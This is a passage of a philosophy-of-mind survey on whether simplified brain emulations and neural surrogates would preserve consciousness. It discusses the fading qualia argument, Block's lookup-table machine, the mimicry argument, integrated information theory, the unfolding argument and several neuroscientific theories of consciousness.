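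It weakens the main argument less, since that argument doesn't treat Joe's reports as data. Chalmers relies on the generalisation that conscious and rational beings can usually judge their own experiences accurately. But this generalisation is based on ordinary brains, where nobody has separated experience from the signals that introspection uses. The thought experiment is designed to separate them if they can be separated, so it is hard to justify assuming that the generalisation still holds there.

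Chalmers replies that molecules in the brain change all the time without affecting its functional organisation. If experience depended on such details, people's qualia might be changing right now without their noticing, and he sees no principled place to draw a line except at functional organisation. But someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue can draw one where a chip replaces a neuron, because a neuron with a replaced protein is still a neuron.

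Another reply appears in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *how to resist the fading qualia argument*. A simulated brain would have the same beliefs about its qualia as the biological original, because introspection depends only on the structure that the simulation preserves. According to the comment, it would be a surprising coincidence if those beliefs were true of one and not the other. Copying explains why the beliefs agree. But if they arise from structure alone and are true because of something else, it is puzzling why they are accurate even in the original.

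Zuboff has an evolutionary version of this worry. Natural selection acts on how a brain functions, so if qualia depended on details that made no difference to function, he would expect them to be disordered, and they are not. A biological theorist can explain this order without accepting that the tissue is dispensable. On this view, the same tissue performs the function and produces the experience in an evolved brain, so the two match until an engineer separates them. This leaves unexplained why the tissue produces experience, but functionalists have not explained why organisation would either.

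Real surrogates aren't exact, which makes a patient's reports somewhat more useful. If he complains that colours look wrong, the surrogate is probably faulty. If he doesn't complain, that is some evidence that the rest of his brain is receiving the right signals, but it doesn't show what the surrogate contributes to his experience.

### Mogensen's middle way

Mogensen tries to answer the fading qualia argument without accepting that conscious people could be badly wrong about their experiences. He starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the brain. As isomorphic chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clearly a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point the statue is no longer definitely a bronze of Aristotle,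 but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

Likewise, Joe never has a faint pink experience. At first he definitely has the original vivid one. Later it is indeterminate whether he has that experience or none, and by the end he definitely has none. He is never both definitely conscious and wrong about his experience, and there is no single neuron whose replacement ends his consciousness. Chalmers doubts that consciousness can have borderline cases. Mogensen replies that it is obviously vague what counts as brain activity, so insisting that consciousness has a sharp boundary comes close to assuming that the biological theory is false.

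Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, one neuron would make the difference. Mogensen argues that this needn't be absurd, and compares it to a sentence about bright yellow socks written more and more faintly in pencil. The socks it describes remain bright yellow until the writing is too faint to be a sentence. Similarly, whatever carries an experience might deteriorate while the scene it represents stays vivid. People examine their experiences mostly by attending to what those experiences represent, so they would hardly notice the deterioration.

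The order of replacement causes a further difficulty. If chips replace all the visual neurons first, one might expect Joe to lose visual experience and keep everything else. He would then be conscious but unaware that he was blind. Mogensen wants to avoid this kind of error, so he needs holism, the view that parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. On this view, Joe has the complete experience or none of it, or it is indeterminate which.

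Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it, so he can't easily use its unpopularity against Mogensen. People who reject it because they favour a local theory such as Lamme's have a separate reason to doubt that introspection is reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) says he is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but wavers on whether holism is believable. He claims to have found weaknesses in Chalmers's argument, not to have refuted it.

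His answer also assumes that every replacement preserves the overall pattern of activity. Isomorphic chips do this by definition. A surrogate may contain nothing that corresponds to the original activity, so a large one could disrupt the pattern as well as change its material. That disruption would give someone with a biological theory a simpler reason to deny that a brain made mostly of surrogates is conscious. For a single small surrogate, they still have to say whether exchanging signals with the surrounding neurons is enough to make it part of the pattern.

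### Replacements that may not exist

Mogensen's earlier version explains two ways in which the principle of organisational invariance is weaker than the claim that minds can run on any material. First, the principle concerns only worlds with our laws of nature, so it allows for isomorphs without experience in worlds with different laws. Second, it states only what a non-biological isomorph would experience if there were one, so it could be true even if the laws of nature made such an isomorph impossible.

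Schwitzgebel, citing Rosa Cao, Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith, thinks a strict functional duplicate of a brain in silicon is probably impossible. Neurons depend on many low-level processes, such as the diffusion of nitric oxide, that may be impossible to reproduce without the same chemistry. According to an earlier version of Mogensen's paper, Cao also sees serious difficulties in getting chips and living neurons to interact properly. Chalmers replies that if silicon can't do what a neuron does, there is no silicon isomorph to serve as a counterexample to the principle. This reply protects the principle but makes it less useful to anyone building an emulation.

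Chalmers also says that his principle of organisational invariance doesn't apply to a system that fails to duplicate the original's organisation. A system with almost the same organisation might have almost the same experiences, but he would need a further argument to show this.

A large surrogate avoids part of the problem with chemistry. If nitric oxide acts only within a region, a surrogate for the whole region doesn't have to reproduce the gas, only its effect on the signals leaving the region. If each neuron were replaced separately, the replacements would have to release and detect the gas. With a larger module, a modeller can leave out more of the chemistry, but less of the internal organisation has to survive. Chalmers's argument may therefore give the least support to the replacements that are easiest to build.

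## The same behaviour from a different internal structure

A surrogate can send the right signals even if its internal workings are quite different from those of the module it replaces. In 1981 Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that talks like a person but only looks up its replies. He used it to argue that behaviour doesn't settle whether something thinks. Defenders of integrated information theory hold that even a neuron-by-neuron emulation on an ordinary computer would experience nothing. Some critics reply that no experiment could test this claim.

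### A machine that converses from a list

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacks the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, which is an improved version of the idea behind the test. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

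People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing every such conversation in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine searches for conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on for the rest of the hour.

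This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, a system's intelligence depends on how it produces its replies as well as on its capacity to reply sensibly. He calls this view psychologism.

Block's psychologism rules out only some ways of producing intelligent behaviour. He would accept Martians as intelligent even if their psychology turned out to be very different from ours. A surrogate can therefore differ from neurons without failing his standard.

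Block also argues that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is too elementary. The fact that programmers thought of all its replies isn't the whole explanation, since a machine whose list came into existence by accident would be no more intelligent. Block admits that he can't say how rich the processing would have to be, so his example gives little guidance on real surrogates, which do far more than search a list.

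### Whether the list's size matters

Block considers the objection that the machine is impossibly large. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The machine can instead store a tree with only one reply to each possible remark. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, this tree has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

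He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This is a good answer to a question about definitions, but the numbers do help somebody who has talked to a machine for an hour and wants to know whether it thinks. No real machine could have stored all the answers, so this one must have worked out at least some of them.

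The surrogate network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained is far too small to store a response to every possible pattern of input, so it must use regularities in how the neuron responds. These needn't be the regularities that the neuron's own mechanisms depend on.

According to Block, Daniel Dennett suggested building the size limit into the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the definition now includes a condition on internal processing. He also finds the condition unclear. Some version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human beings might not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

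A behaviourist can instead look for something wrong with the machine's behaviour. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine can't, for example, discuss this morning's news or continue after the hour is up, but Block had answers to both. The programmers could imitate a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years, and people can't keep up a conversation for 500 years either. These answers protect the logical point, but learning from events over several decades is even further beyond what a stored list could achieve.

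Block ends with a case much closer to brain emulation, a robot whose computer uses a theory of neurophysiology and the current states of all your neurons to work out what you would do next. He thinks this robot, too, is arguably not intelligent, because it manipulates descriptions of your thinking and may not do any thinking itself. He calls this argument incomplete, and it is much weaker than the rest of his case, because the list seems stupid for the simplicity of its processing, and a simulation of 86 billion neurons is not simple. In a note, Block adds that some systems of this general kind would be intelligent, and that others are not because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. An emulation's stored values do affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons they represent, at least as the program describes them. Whether that is enough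 depends on whether the hardware must have the same pattern too.

### Resemblance that comes from fitting

Engineers fit a surrogate to the original's outputs, so the outputs are expected to agree. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that when a system is built to mimic another, this affects what one can infer from its behaviour.

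They start with mimicry in animals. In the standard example, monarch butterflies are toxic and predators avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because predators avoid it too. The pattern is good evidence that a monarch is toxic but not that a viceroy is, since the predators' reaction would explain the viceroy's pattern whether or not viceroys were toxic. Mimicry in this sense requires a model, a mimic and a receiver that treats the model's visible feature as a sign of something else.

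Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this to AI systems trained to produce humanlike text for human readers. When a person says she is pleased to help, her words are evidence that she is pleased, but the same words from a system trained to imitate such text are not normally enough to support that conclusion. Somebody who thinks the system has feelings therefore needs another reason, though the argument doesn't show that it lacks them.

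Most surrogates for parts of a brain are not mimics by this definition. A surrogate for a neuron sends spikes to other neurons, which don't treat the spikes as signs of experience, and Schwitzgebel and Pober say that imitation without the right kind of receiver isn't mimicry. Their argument applies more directly if engineers keep adjusting an emulation until the person's family accept it, because the family are then the receivers. Their acceptance is weak evidence that any of the processes producing the emulation's words are the same as the person's.

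The argument can also be made more generally, without a receiver. If the fitting works, a surrogate will match the module on data like its training data whether or not their inner states correspond, so that match is almost no evidence of a shared inner cause. As with the fly models, a match on something the engineers didn't fit is better evidence. For example, a surrogate fitted only to waking activity might respond correctly to an anaesthetic.

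When an emulation is built from a scan, correct behaviour is good evidence that its makers copied the relevant structure, provided they measured the parts and never adjusted them to produce that behaviour. The evidence weakens with every number they tune to get the behaviour right.

Fitting sometimes recovers the original mechanism. When Beniaguev and colleagues trained a one-unit network on an integrate-and-fire neuron, they could read the neuron's time constant from the network's weights. Schwitzgebel and Pober also allow for this, noting that the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. As with the one-bit memory, a small surrogate that passes demanding tests is more likely to have some of the original's organisation, though perhaps only at a coarse grain.

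### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, a system's consciousness depends on how its physical parts affect one another, and its behaviour matters only as evidence. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* that the theory starts from five properties they take every experience to have: it exists for its own subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has a structure. IIT researchers then look for physical systems with corresponding properties.

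To apply it, one describes a system as a set of units that are each on or off, with a table of the probability of each next state given each present state. In principle, an experimenter could obtain the table by putting the system into each state and watching what follows. φ (phi) then measures how much the system's power over its own states depends on its being one whole. To calculate φ, one cuts the system into parts, replaces the signals across the cut with noise, and finds the cut that makes the least difference.

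Suppose units A and B each copy the other's last state. Cutting the connection from B to A, by replacing its signal with noise, makes A's next state equally likely to be 0 or 1 instead of certain, a loss of one bit. Cutting the connection from A to B has the same effect on B. Every cut loses information, so φ is above zero.

Now suppose that B still copies A, but A copies a signal from outside. B has no effect on A, so cutting the path from B to A changes nothing, and φ is zero. The same kind of cut changes nothing in any purely feedforward network, where signals go only from earlier layers to later ones, so its φ is zero however many units it has.

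In the theory, a set of units is a conscious whole, called a complex, only if its φ is higher than that of any overlapping set. A related quantity, capital Φ, is supposed to measure how much consciousness a complex has. It adds up the causes and effects specified within the complex and the relations among them.

Marshall and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence from human brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but isn't essential for consciousness, which they attribute to its largely separate, feedforward circuits. During some seizures, neurons across the brain fire together and the person loses consciousness, perhaps because few different states are then possible. Researchers have built a clinical test on the theory's early idea that consciousness needs both variety and integration. They stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical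 response is. The result distinguishes well between conscious and unconscious states in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury.

This is fairly good evidence that complex, integrated activity accompanies consciousness in people. However, the test doesn't calculate φ, which is far too hard to compute for a brain, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that proponents of many newer theories also claim to explain the same findings. So the test's success lends little support to what IIT implies about feedforward networks and computers.

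### Why an emulation might not be conscious

In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch consider a computer that simulates the biophysics of every relevant neuron and synapse, and conclude that it would probably not be conscious. They argue that consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical computer. A simulated brain has only a simulated Φ, just as a computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend the space around the machine.

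In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) designed a simple stored-program computer of 117 units to simulate a system of four logic units. They report that the computer goes through eight updates for each step of the original, and then always shows the correct next state. The four units form a single complex with a high Φ for their number. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

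The researchers then had the computer simulate a different four-unit system. The new system's causal structure was quite different from the first's, but the computer's structure stayed much the same. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes the computer as a mere aggregate of "dust" and says its small complexes have nothing to do with what it is simulating.

IIT allows a complex to have large units that change over several time steps, so whole registers or circuits can be treated as single units. But Marshall and colleagues report that no coarser description of the computer reproduces the original's structure. One reason is that many of the computer's signals have to pass through the same few components.

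If the theory is right and the result holds for large computers, no emulation on ordinary hardware would be conscious, however detailed, so simplifying one would lose no consciousness. Replacing a detailed model of the visual cortex with a surrogate changes the program but not the processor's wiring.

The hardware would matter a great deal, though. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic chips, whose physical circuits imitate neurons and their connections, could qualify. Under the theory, simplifying an emulation on such chips could make a difference again, because removing feedback connections, or replacing a thousand physical neurons with one processor running a surrogate, would change the causal structure.

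The comparison with a star is less convincing than the calculation. Functionalists and defenders of IIT disagree about whether consciousness is like gravity, which a simulation doesn't produce, or like addition, which a simulated calculator does perform. The result for the 117-unit computer follows from IIT's definitions, so it gives people who don't already accept those definitions no reason to reject functionalism.

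### The unfolding argument

*The unfolding argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) objects that theories like IIT are either false or outside science. The paper calls these causal structure theories, a group that also includes recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback between neurons.

The argument relies on a mathematical fact about networks with feedback. Suppose that a network's state s changes according to

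s(t + 1) = f(s(t), u(t))

where u(t) is its input at step t. To copy T steps of its behaviour without feedback, an engineer builds T copies of the circuit that computes f. The first copy receives the starting state and the first input and passes its result to the second copy, which also receives the second input, and so on. Every output is the same as the original's, but each copy acts only once and no signal ever returns to an earlier one. The network has been unfolded in time.

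Unfolding the one-bit memory for a hundred steps takes a hundred copies of a very small circuit, far less than a complete lookup table would need. Unfolding an hour of a human brain in millisecond steps would take 3.6 million copies of its 86 billion neurons, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ neurons. Nobody could build that today, but the number is far smaller than Block's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so the objection that the machine is impossibly large is much weaker here.

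From this fact, Doerig and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Scientists learn about consciousness from what people say and do.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment on inputs and outputs can therefore tell the two apart.
4. Looking inside doesn't help, because nobody knows in advance which internal features go with consciousness.
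5. So if a theory treats one network as conscious and the other as not, no experiment can support it. If its defenders let reports decide, the feedforward network's reports refute it.

Two existing surrogates reproduce the same pyramidal cell about equally well but have different internal structures. The convolutional network from Beniaguev's group is feedforward, whereas the ELM neuron feeds its memory values back into its next step. If each were built directly as a physical circuit and tested on its own, the first would have a φ of zero according to IIT, but the second could have a φ above zero. Within a brain this difference might disappear, because signals that leave a feedforward module can return to it through the surrounding neurons.

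An unfolded network also resembles the original more than a lookup table does. Each of the original's successive states occurs in a different copy, on separate hardware, and causes the next state in the next copy. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the sequence of states and their causes could accept the unfolded network as conscious, but a defender of IIT can't.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two electronic circuits that could each run a tollbooth. Both store three bits and go through eight internal states, which correspond one-to-one between the circuits. Only one circuit has feedback between its components, so the other's φ is guaranteed to be zero. This difference comes only from which pattern of bits each circuit uses to represent each state.

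A counter from 0 to 7 shows how this can happen. In ordinary binary, the lowest bit flips at every step, the middle bit flips when the lowest is 1, and the highest flips when both of the others are 1. Each bit depends only on itself and lower bits, so higher bits never affect lower ones. Engineers sometimes label the states with a Gray code instead, in which only one bit changes at a time (000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100). The lowest bit's next value then depends on the two higher bits, so influence runs in both directions. The two counters still go through the same states in the same order. It is hard to believe that an engineer's choice of labels could make one counter conscious and the other not, but a defender of IIT can reply that the labels determine the physical wiring, and that consciousness depends on the wiring.

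### Replies to the unfolding argument

The most common reply rejects the fourth step. Scientists routinely test a theory where they can check it and then apply it where they can't. Marshall and colleagues propose testing IIT in healthy adults, whose reports nobody doubts, and then extending it to infants, animals and machines. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) discusses a similar published defence of IIT, according to which it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human when comparing one with a black box.

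This reply shows that experiments on brains can count against IIT, as they would if people reported vivid experiences while their brains had almost no integrated activity. The reply doesn't explain how experiments could show that integration itself matters, rather than something that always accompanies it in brains. Evolved brains have a great deal of feedback, possibly because it allows complex behaviour with fewer neurons, so integration and complex behaviour normally occur together. Separating them would require an unfolded brain or something like it, and its reports would be the same whether or not integration matters.

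Other defenders of the theory appeal to first-person experience, since each of us knows we are conscious without measuring any outputs. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that the theory makes consciousness epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects. They argue that if a system without experience would say all the same things as a conscious one, we can't trust what people say about their experiences. But the theory's five starting points rest on such reports, so accepting the theory undermines the reasons for believing it.

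The objection that consciousness would have no effects is too strong. A match can cause a fire even though a lighter could also have started it, and feedback in a person's brain can cause a report even though an unfolded network would have produced the same words. The worry that we couldn't trust people's reports of their experience, which gradual replacement also raised, is harder to answer. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defends the theory's separation of function from experience by saying that whether a system is conscious depends on its causal structure. That states the view clearly but doesn't explain why the reports would be reliable.

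### A problem for other theories too

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel showed in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) that the difficulty extends beyond theories about feedback. They describe any test of a theory of consciousness as a comparison between the experience the theory predicts from data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, and the experience the experimenter infers from the system's reports or behaviour. If the two differ, the theory fails the test.

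Suppose we replace the system with another that gives the same reports but has a different internal structure, for which the theory predicts a different experience. The experience inferred from the reports stays the same, so at most one of the two predictions can match it, and the theory fails for at least one of the systems. If we can always vary the internal structure in this way without changing the reports, every theory that distinguishes between systems by their internal structure is already false.

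Kleiner and Hoel also consider the opposite case, in which prediction and inference can never disagree. An example is a theory that defines consciousness as the capacity to give certain reports. It passes every test only because no result could count against it.

The dilemma therefore applies to both sides of the debate about surrogates. People who require the organisation to match at the level of neurons face the first problem, because they predict that a brain and a surrogate with the same outputs will have different experiences. People who say that matching behaviour is always enough face the second.

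One can avoid the first problem by giving some reports less weight than others. The mimicry argument gives a reason to discount a system's reports about its experiences if engineers fitted it to produce such reports. The experimenter would then infer less from the surrogate's report than from the original's, and the surrogate would no longer refute the theory. This doesn't help with an unfolded network, because its builders copied the original's circuit and never fitted anything to the original's reports. A defender of IIT therefore needs some other reason to distrust the unfolded network's reports.

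Kleiner and Hoel's result also depends on accepting inferences about systems that nobody has built, and a scientist can reasonably decline to treat an imaginary machine's reports as data. But surrogates for brain regions are meant to be built, and once people rely on them, somebody will have to decide whether their reports count as data. Further behavioural tests could not settle this, because the surrogates would pass the same tests whether or not their reports should count.

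### Can a coarser description have more causal power?

In 2013, Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi argued that a coarse description of a system can have more causal power than a detailed one. They called this causal emergence. If they are right, dropping detail could sometimes preserve everything important about how a module works, or even make it clearer.

They measure causal power with *effective information*. To do this, they set the system to each of its possible states equally often, let it run for one step, and calculate how many bits of information the resulting state gives about the initial state.

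Consider an example system with eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with probability 1/7, and the eighth always leads to itself. If one sets the system to each state equally often, all eight are equally likely to come next, so the next state has 3 bits of uncertainty. Randomness within the group of seven accounts for 7/8 × log₂7, or about 2.46 bits. The effective information is the remainder, about 0.54 bits.

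If we group the first seven states as A and call the eighth B, A always leads to A, and B to B. When we set the system to A and B equally often, we can always tell from the next state which one we chose, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has nearly twice as much effective information as the detailed one.

The grouping is also a perfect coarse-graining, with the simple rule "A stays A, B stays B".

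The objection is that the extra information comes from changing how often one sets each state. Setting the eight detailed states equally often means setting the group of seven 7/8 of the time. Setting A and B in those proportions gives the coarse description 0.54 bits as well. Setting the eighth state half the time, and dividing the other half equally among the seven, gives the detailed description 1 bit, the same as the coarse one. With the same interventions, grouping states can never add information about which intervention was made.

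Hoel has compared choosing a description to choosing a code for a noisy telephone line, where a good code lets the receiver recover more of the message. The comparison supports the objection as much as the original claim, because at most 1 bit can be sent through the eight-state system in one step, at either level of description. Grouping the states makes a good code easy to find but doesn't raise this limit.

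A high score therefore shows that a summary is predictable and leaves out a lot of noise, but not that the rest of the brain doesn't depend on the missing detail. If a neighbouring module responds only when this one is in its third state, replacing the seven states with A will disrupt the neighbour, even though the effective information has gone up.

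## How much detail theories of consciousness require

Effective information can't show which of a module's details matter for consciousness. That requires a theory of what consciousness depends on, stated at some level of detail. If the theory describes the required organisation too coarsely, systems that plainly feel nothing will qualify as conscious, and if it describes it in too much detail, only a human brain will qualify.

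### Too coarse or too fine

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block called a theory liberal if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them.

Suppose a theory defines pain as the state that results from skin damage and causes both a cry of "ouch" and worry, which in turn wrinkles the brow. Block points out that an engineer could meet this definition with some artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states linked in the right way. A longer list of states doesn't remove the problem. In another example, little men inside a hollow head each carry out one rule from a table that describes you. When the card on the wall reads G and a certain light comes on, one of them presses a button and changes the card to M. Block doubts that this system feels anything, although it goes through all the states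 in the table.

The problem gets worse if the theory also does not specify what the inputs and outputs are. A rich sheikh could then, in principle, manipulate the Bolivian economy until its credits, debits and growth rates affected one another in the same pattern as his own mental states. Block is certain that no economy could have a mind.

Block's example of chauvinism involves Martians who trade with us, read our novels and seem to enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian and human minds are as different as two designs for the same job could be. For instance, one relies on stored answers where the other computes them. Block thinks it would be crude to conclude that the Martians don't think or enjoy anything, but a theory that requires human psychology implies that they don't.

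Block gives a principle that counts against surrogates. If the only reason to think a system has a mind is that somebody built it to be functionally equivalent to us, then differences in its internal processing or physiology are reasons for doubt. The Martians also differ from us inside, but the principle doesn't apply to them because nobody built them to match us, so they are a weaker precedent for accepting surrogates than they seem.

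In a note, Block considers a billion little men who each simulate one of your neurons. He admits that our intuitions about this system seem unclear, because it would share your psychological mechanisms. A point-neuron emulation models the brain at roughly this level of detail, so Block's more famous examples are weak evidence against such emulations.

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, suggest that philosophers have made brains look more varied than minds by describing the two at different levels of detail. Philosophers say that a human and an octopus can both be hungry although their brains are very different, which compares hunger coarsely and brains finely. In finer detail, octopus hunger also differs from human hunger, for example in which foods the animal looks for and how. At a coarser level, neuroscientists find the same brain areas in different species.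 Korbinian Brodmann, who drew the best-known map of the cortex in 1909, studied 55 species and gave matching areas the same numbers. Bechtel and Mundale argue that mental and brain differences mostly correspond when both are described at the same level of detail. Which level to use depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Their advice is hard to apply strictly because there is no common scale for judging whether a description of hunger is as fine-grained as a description of a brain area. There is also evidence that different mechanisms can do the same job. In *Functional kinds in the special sciences*, Weiskopf (2020) compares early vision across species and finds distinct mechanisms with shared functions at several levels. He argues that matching them doesn't require an artificially coarse category.

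Still, the point about grain helps with replacements, because "does it preserve consciousness?" can mean at least three things. The replacement might preserve some experience, the same general kind of experience, or exactly the experience the original would have had. An emulation too coarse to preserve that exact experience could still feel hungry.

### Broadcasting and self-representation

Two families of theory tolerate a lot of simplification. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed it into a theory of the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes. The person can then describe it, remember it and plan around it. The best evidence comes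 from words flashed so briefly that people only sometimes see them. A word they miss activates mainly sensory areas, and the activity soon fades. When they see the word, activity spreads to the frontal and parietal lobes and lasts longer.

Because the theory concerns communication between modules, it largely doesn't specify what happens inside them. A surrogate for the system that recognises faces would meet the theory's requirements as long as it kept sending its results to the workspace and responding to what came back. A surrogate for a larger part of the brain could lose the broadcast that the theory requires. Suppose a modeller fits one network to all the inputs and outputs of the frontal and parietal lobes. One part of that network might signal to the speech system that an apple is red, while an unconnected part sends the same information to the memory system. Both signals would be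 correct, but they would not come from a shared broadcast.

A workspace also needs specific information to broadcast. In a whole-brain model with one set of averages per region, high activity in a face region could show that somebody is there but not who it is. Dividing the region into 100 small populations, each with either high or low activity, would allow 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns. Mean-field models can therefore satisfy the theory, but only if they have far more populations than current whole-brain models do.

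According to higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal did much to develop, a mental state is conscious if the person represents herself as being in it. These theories fit blindsight well. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can point to objects with accuracy well above chance while insisting that they see nothing. Visual information guides their hands, but they don't represent themselves as seeing.

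On this view, surrogates can replace the modules that process colours and shapes, but replacing the module that represents the person's own states is riskier. A network fitted to that module's outputs might give the right reports without the matching inner states. Engineers could look for a state that stands for seeing red by changing the network's inner states and observing its outputs. If changing one state alters the report, the stated confidence and the later memory together, that state is a reasonable candidate for a self-representation. If each output has to be changed separately, the network probably lacks one.

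People who favour coarse theories can point out that consciousness is robust. Fever, alcohol and caffeine alter neurons throughout the brain, and surgeons can remove large pieces of it, yet the person usually stays conscious. This is good evidence that consciousness doesn't depend on exact reaction rates or spike times. It is weaker evidence that consciousness doesn't need the mechanisms a simplified model leaves out entirely, because a feverish brain still has all of them. Fever and alcohol also change what experience is like, so robustness is better evidence that a simplified emulation would have some experience than that it would have the same experience as the original brain.

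Critics usually object that both families of theories explain which information people can use and report, but not why there is any experience. Defenders reply that once all such use and reporting is explained, a theory of consciousness has nothing left to explain. The rival theories that follow all assume that something is left.

### Feedback between sensory areas

In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, a visual experience depends on signals that return from later visual areas to earlier ones. The first wave of activity sweeps forward through the visual system within about a tenth of a second. Lamme thinks this wave is unconscious on its own, however much processing it does.

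Lamme and his colleagues reported supporting evidence from monkeys in 1998. In awake animals, neurons in the primary visual cortex first respond to the lines in a patterned image, then respond more strongly to lines that belong to a figure than to lines in the background. Anaesthesia removed this later difference but left the early response largely intact. The later difference probably depends on feedback, so feedback disappeared along with consciousness. But anaesthesia disrupts much else, including communication with the frontal lobes, so a workspace theorist can accept the finding and say that feedback matters because it helps information reach the workspace.

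The theory requires feedback between areas, but not detailed neurons. Point neurons can provide this feedback, and so can mean-field populations if there are enough of them to represent an image. Whether surrogates provide it depends on where the modeller draws the boundaries. If two visual areas each have their own surrogate, signals still pass back and forth between them. If one feedforward network replaces both areas, the rest of the brain receives the same signals, but the feedback between the two areas is lost.

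The unfolding argument therefore applies here too, and Lamme's supporters have to say that evidence from the brain can justify a theory that is then used to reject some reports.

### Coupling inside a single cell

Another theory requires detail within individual neurons. A layer 5 pyramidal cell has its cell body deep in the cortex and a long trunk that rises to a tuft of branches near the surface. The branches around the cell body receive mostly sensory signals passing forward through the cortex, and the tuft receives mostly feedback from other regions. If both inputs arrive within a few tens of milliseconds of each other, they can trigger a calcium spike in the upper trunk, which makes the cell fire a burst.

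In *Cellular Mechanisms of Conscious Processing*, Aru, Suzuki and Larkum (2020) propose that conscious processing depends on these cells combining the two streams flexibly. Suzuki and Larkum had earlier used light to stimulate the tufts in mice. This strongly affected the cell bodies when the mice were awake, but three different anaesthetics nearly abolished the effect. So anaesthesia seems to disconnect the two ends of the cell. Most theories of consciousness lack a finding this specific. But it is still a correlation, and losing the connection would also weaken feedback between regions, which Lamme's theory and workspace theory would predict. In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) argue that present AI systems lack such features, and that this is one reason to doubt they are conscious.

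A simple calculation shows why a point neuron can't reproduce the coupling. Let b be the input near the cell body and t the input to the tuft. A point neuron responds to a weighted sum

s = pb + qt

and fires more as s increases. Suppose the real cell bursts for b = 5 and t = 5 but responds weakly to 10 units of either input alone. The three sums are 5p + 5q, 10p and 10q. The first is exactly halfway between the other two, so it can't be larger than both. Whatever weights the modeller chooses, the point neuron will respond at least as much to one of the separate inputs as to the combination.

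Dividing the cell into two compartments, with a rule that lets them amplify each other, fixes this with little extra computation. Averaging over a population brings the problem back. If 50 of 100 cells receive strong sensory input and the other 50 receive strong feedback, none bursts. If the same 50 cells receive both and the rest receive neither, 50 burst, although the average inputs are unchanged. A mean-field model would need an extra variable for how much the two inputs overlap.

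Beniaguev's and Spieler's groups trained their surrogate networks to reproduce a layer 5 pyramidal cell, so a good version would produce the burst. It is unclear whether that version would satisfy the theory. A functionalist can say that the coupling matters because it controls whether feedback influences what the cortex sends on, so anything that combines the streams in the same way would serve. The proposal that consciousness depends on flexible integration fits that reading. But if the integration has to be an electrical event inside one cell, no software model has it, even one with thousands of compartments.

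### Functions that only biology can perform

Some philosophers accept that function is what matters but doubt that anything very different from a brain could perform the brain's functions. Cao (2022) calls herself a chauvinistic functionalist in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. She argues that many materials can do the work of a component with one simple job, but a neuron has many jobs that interfere with one another.

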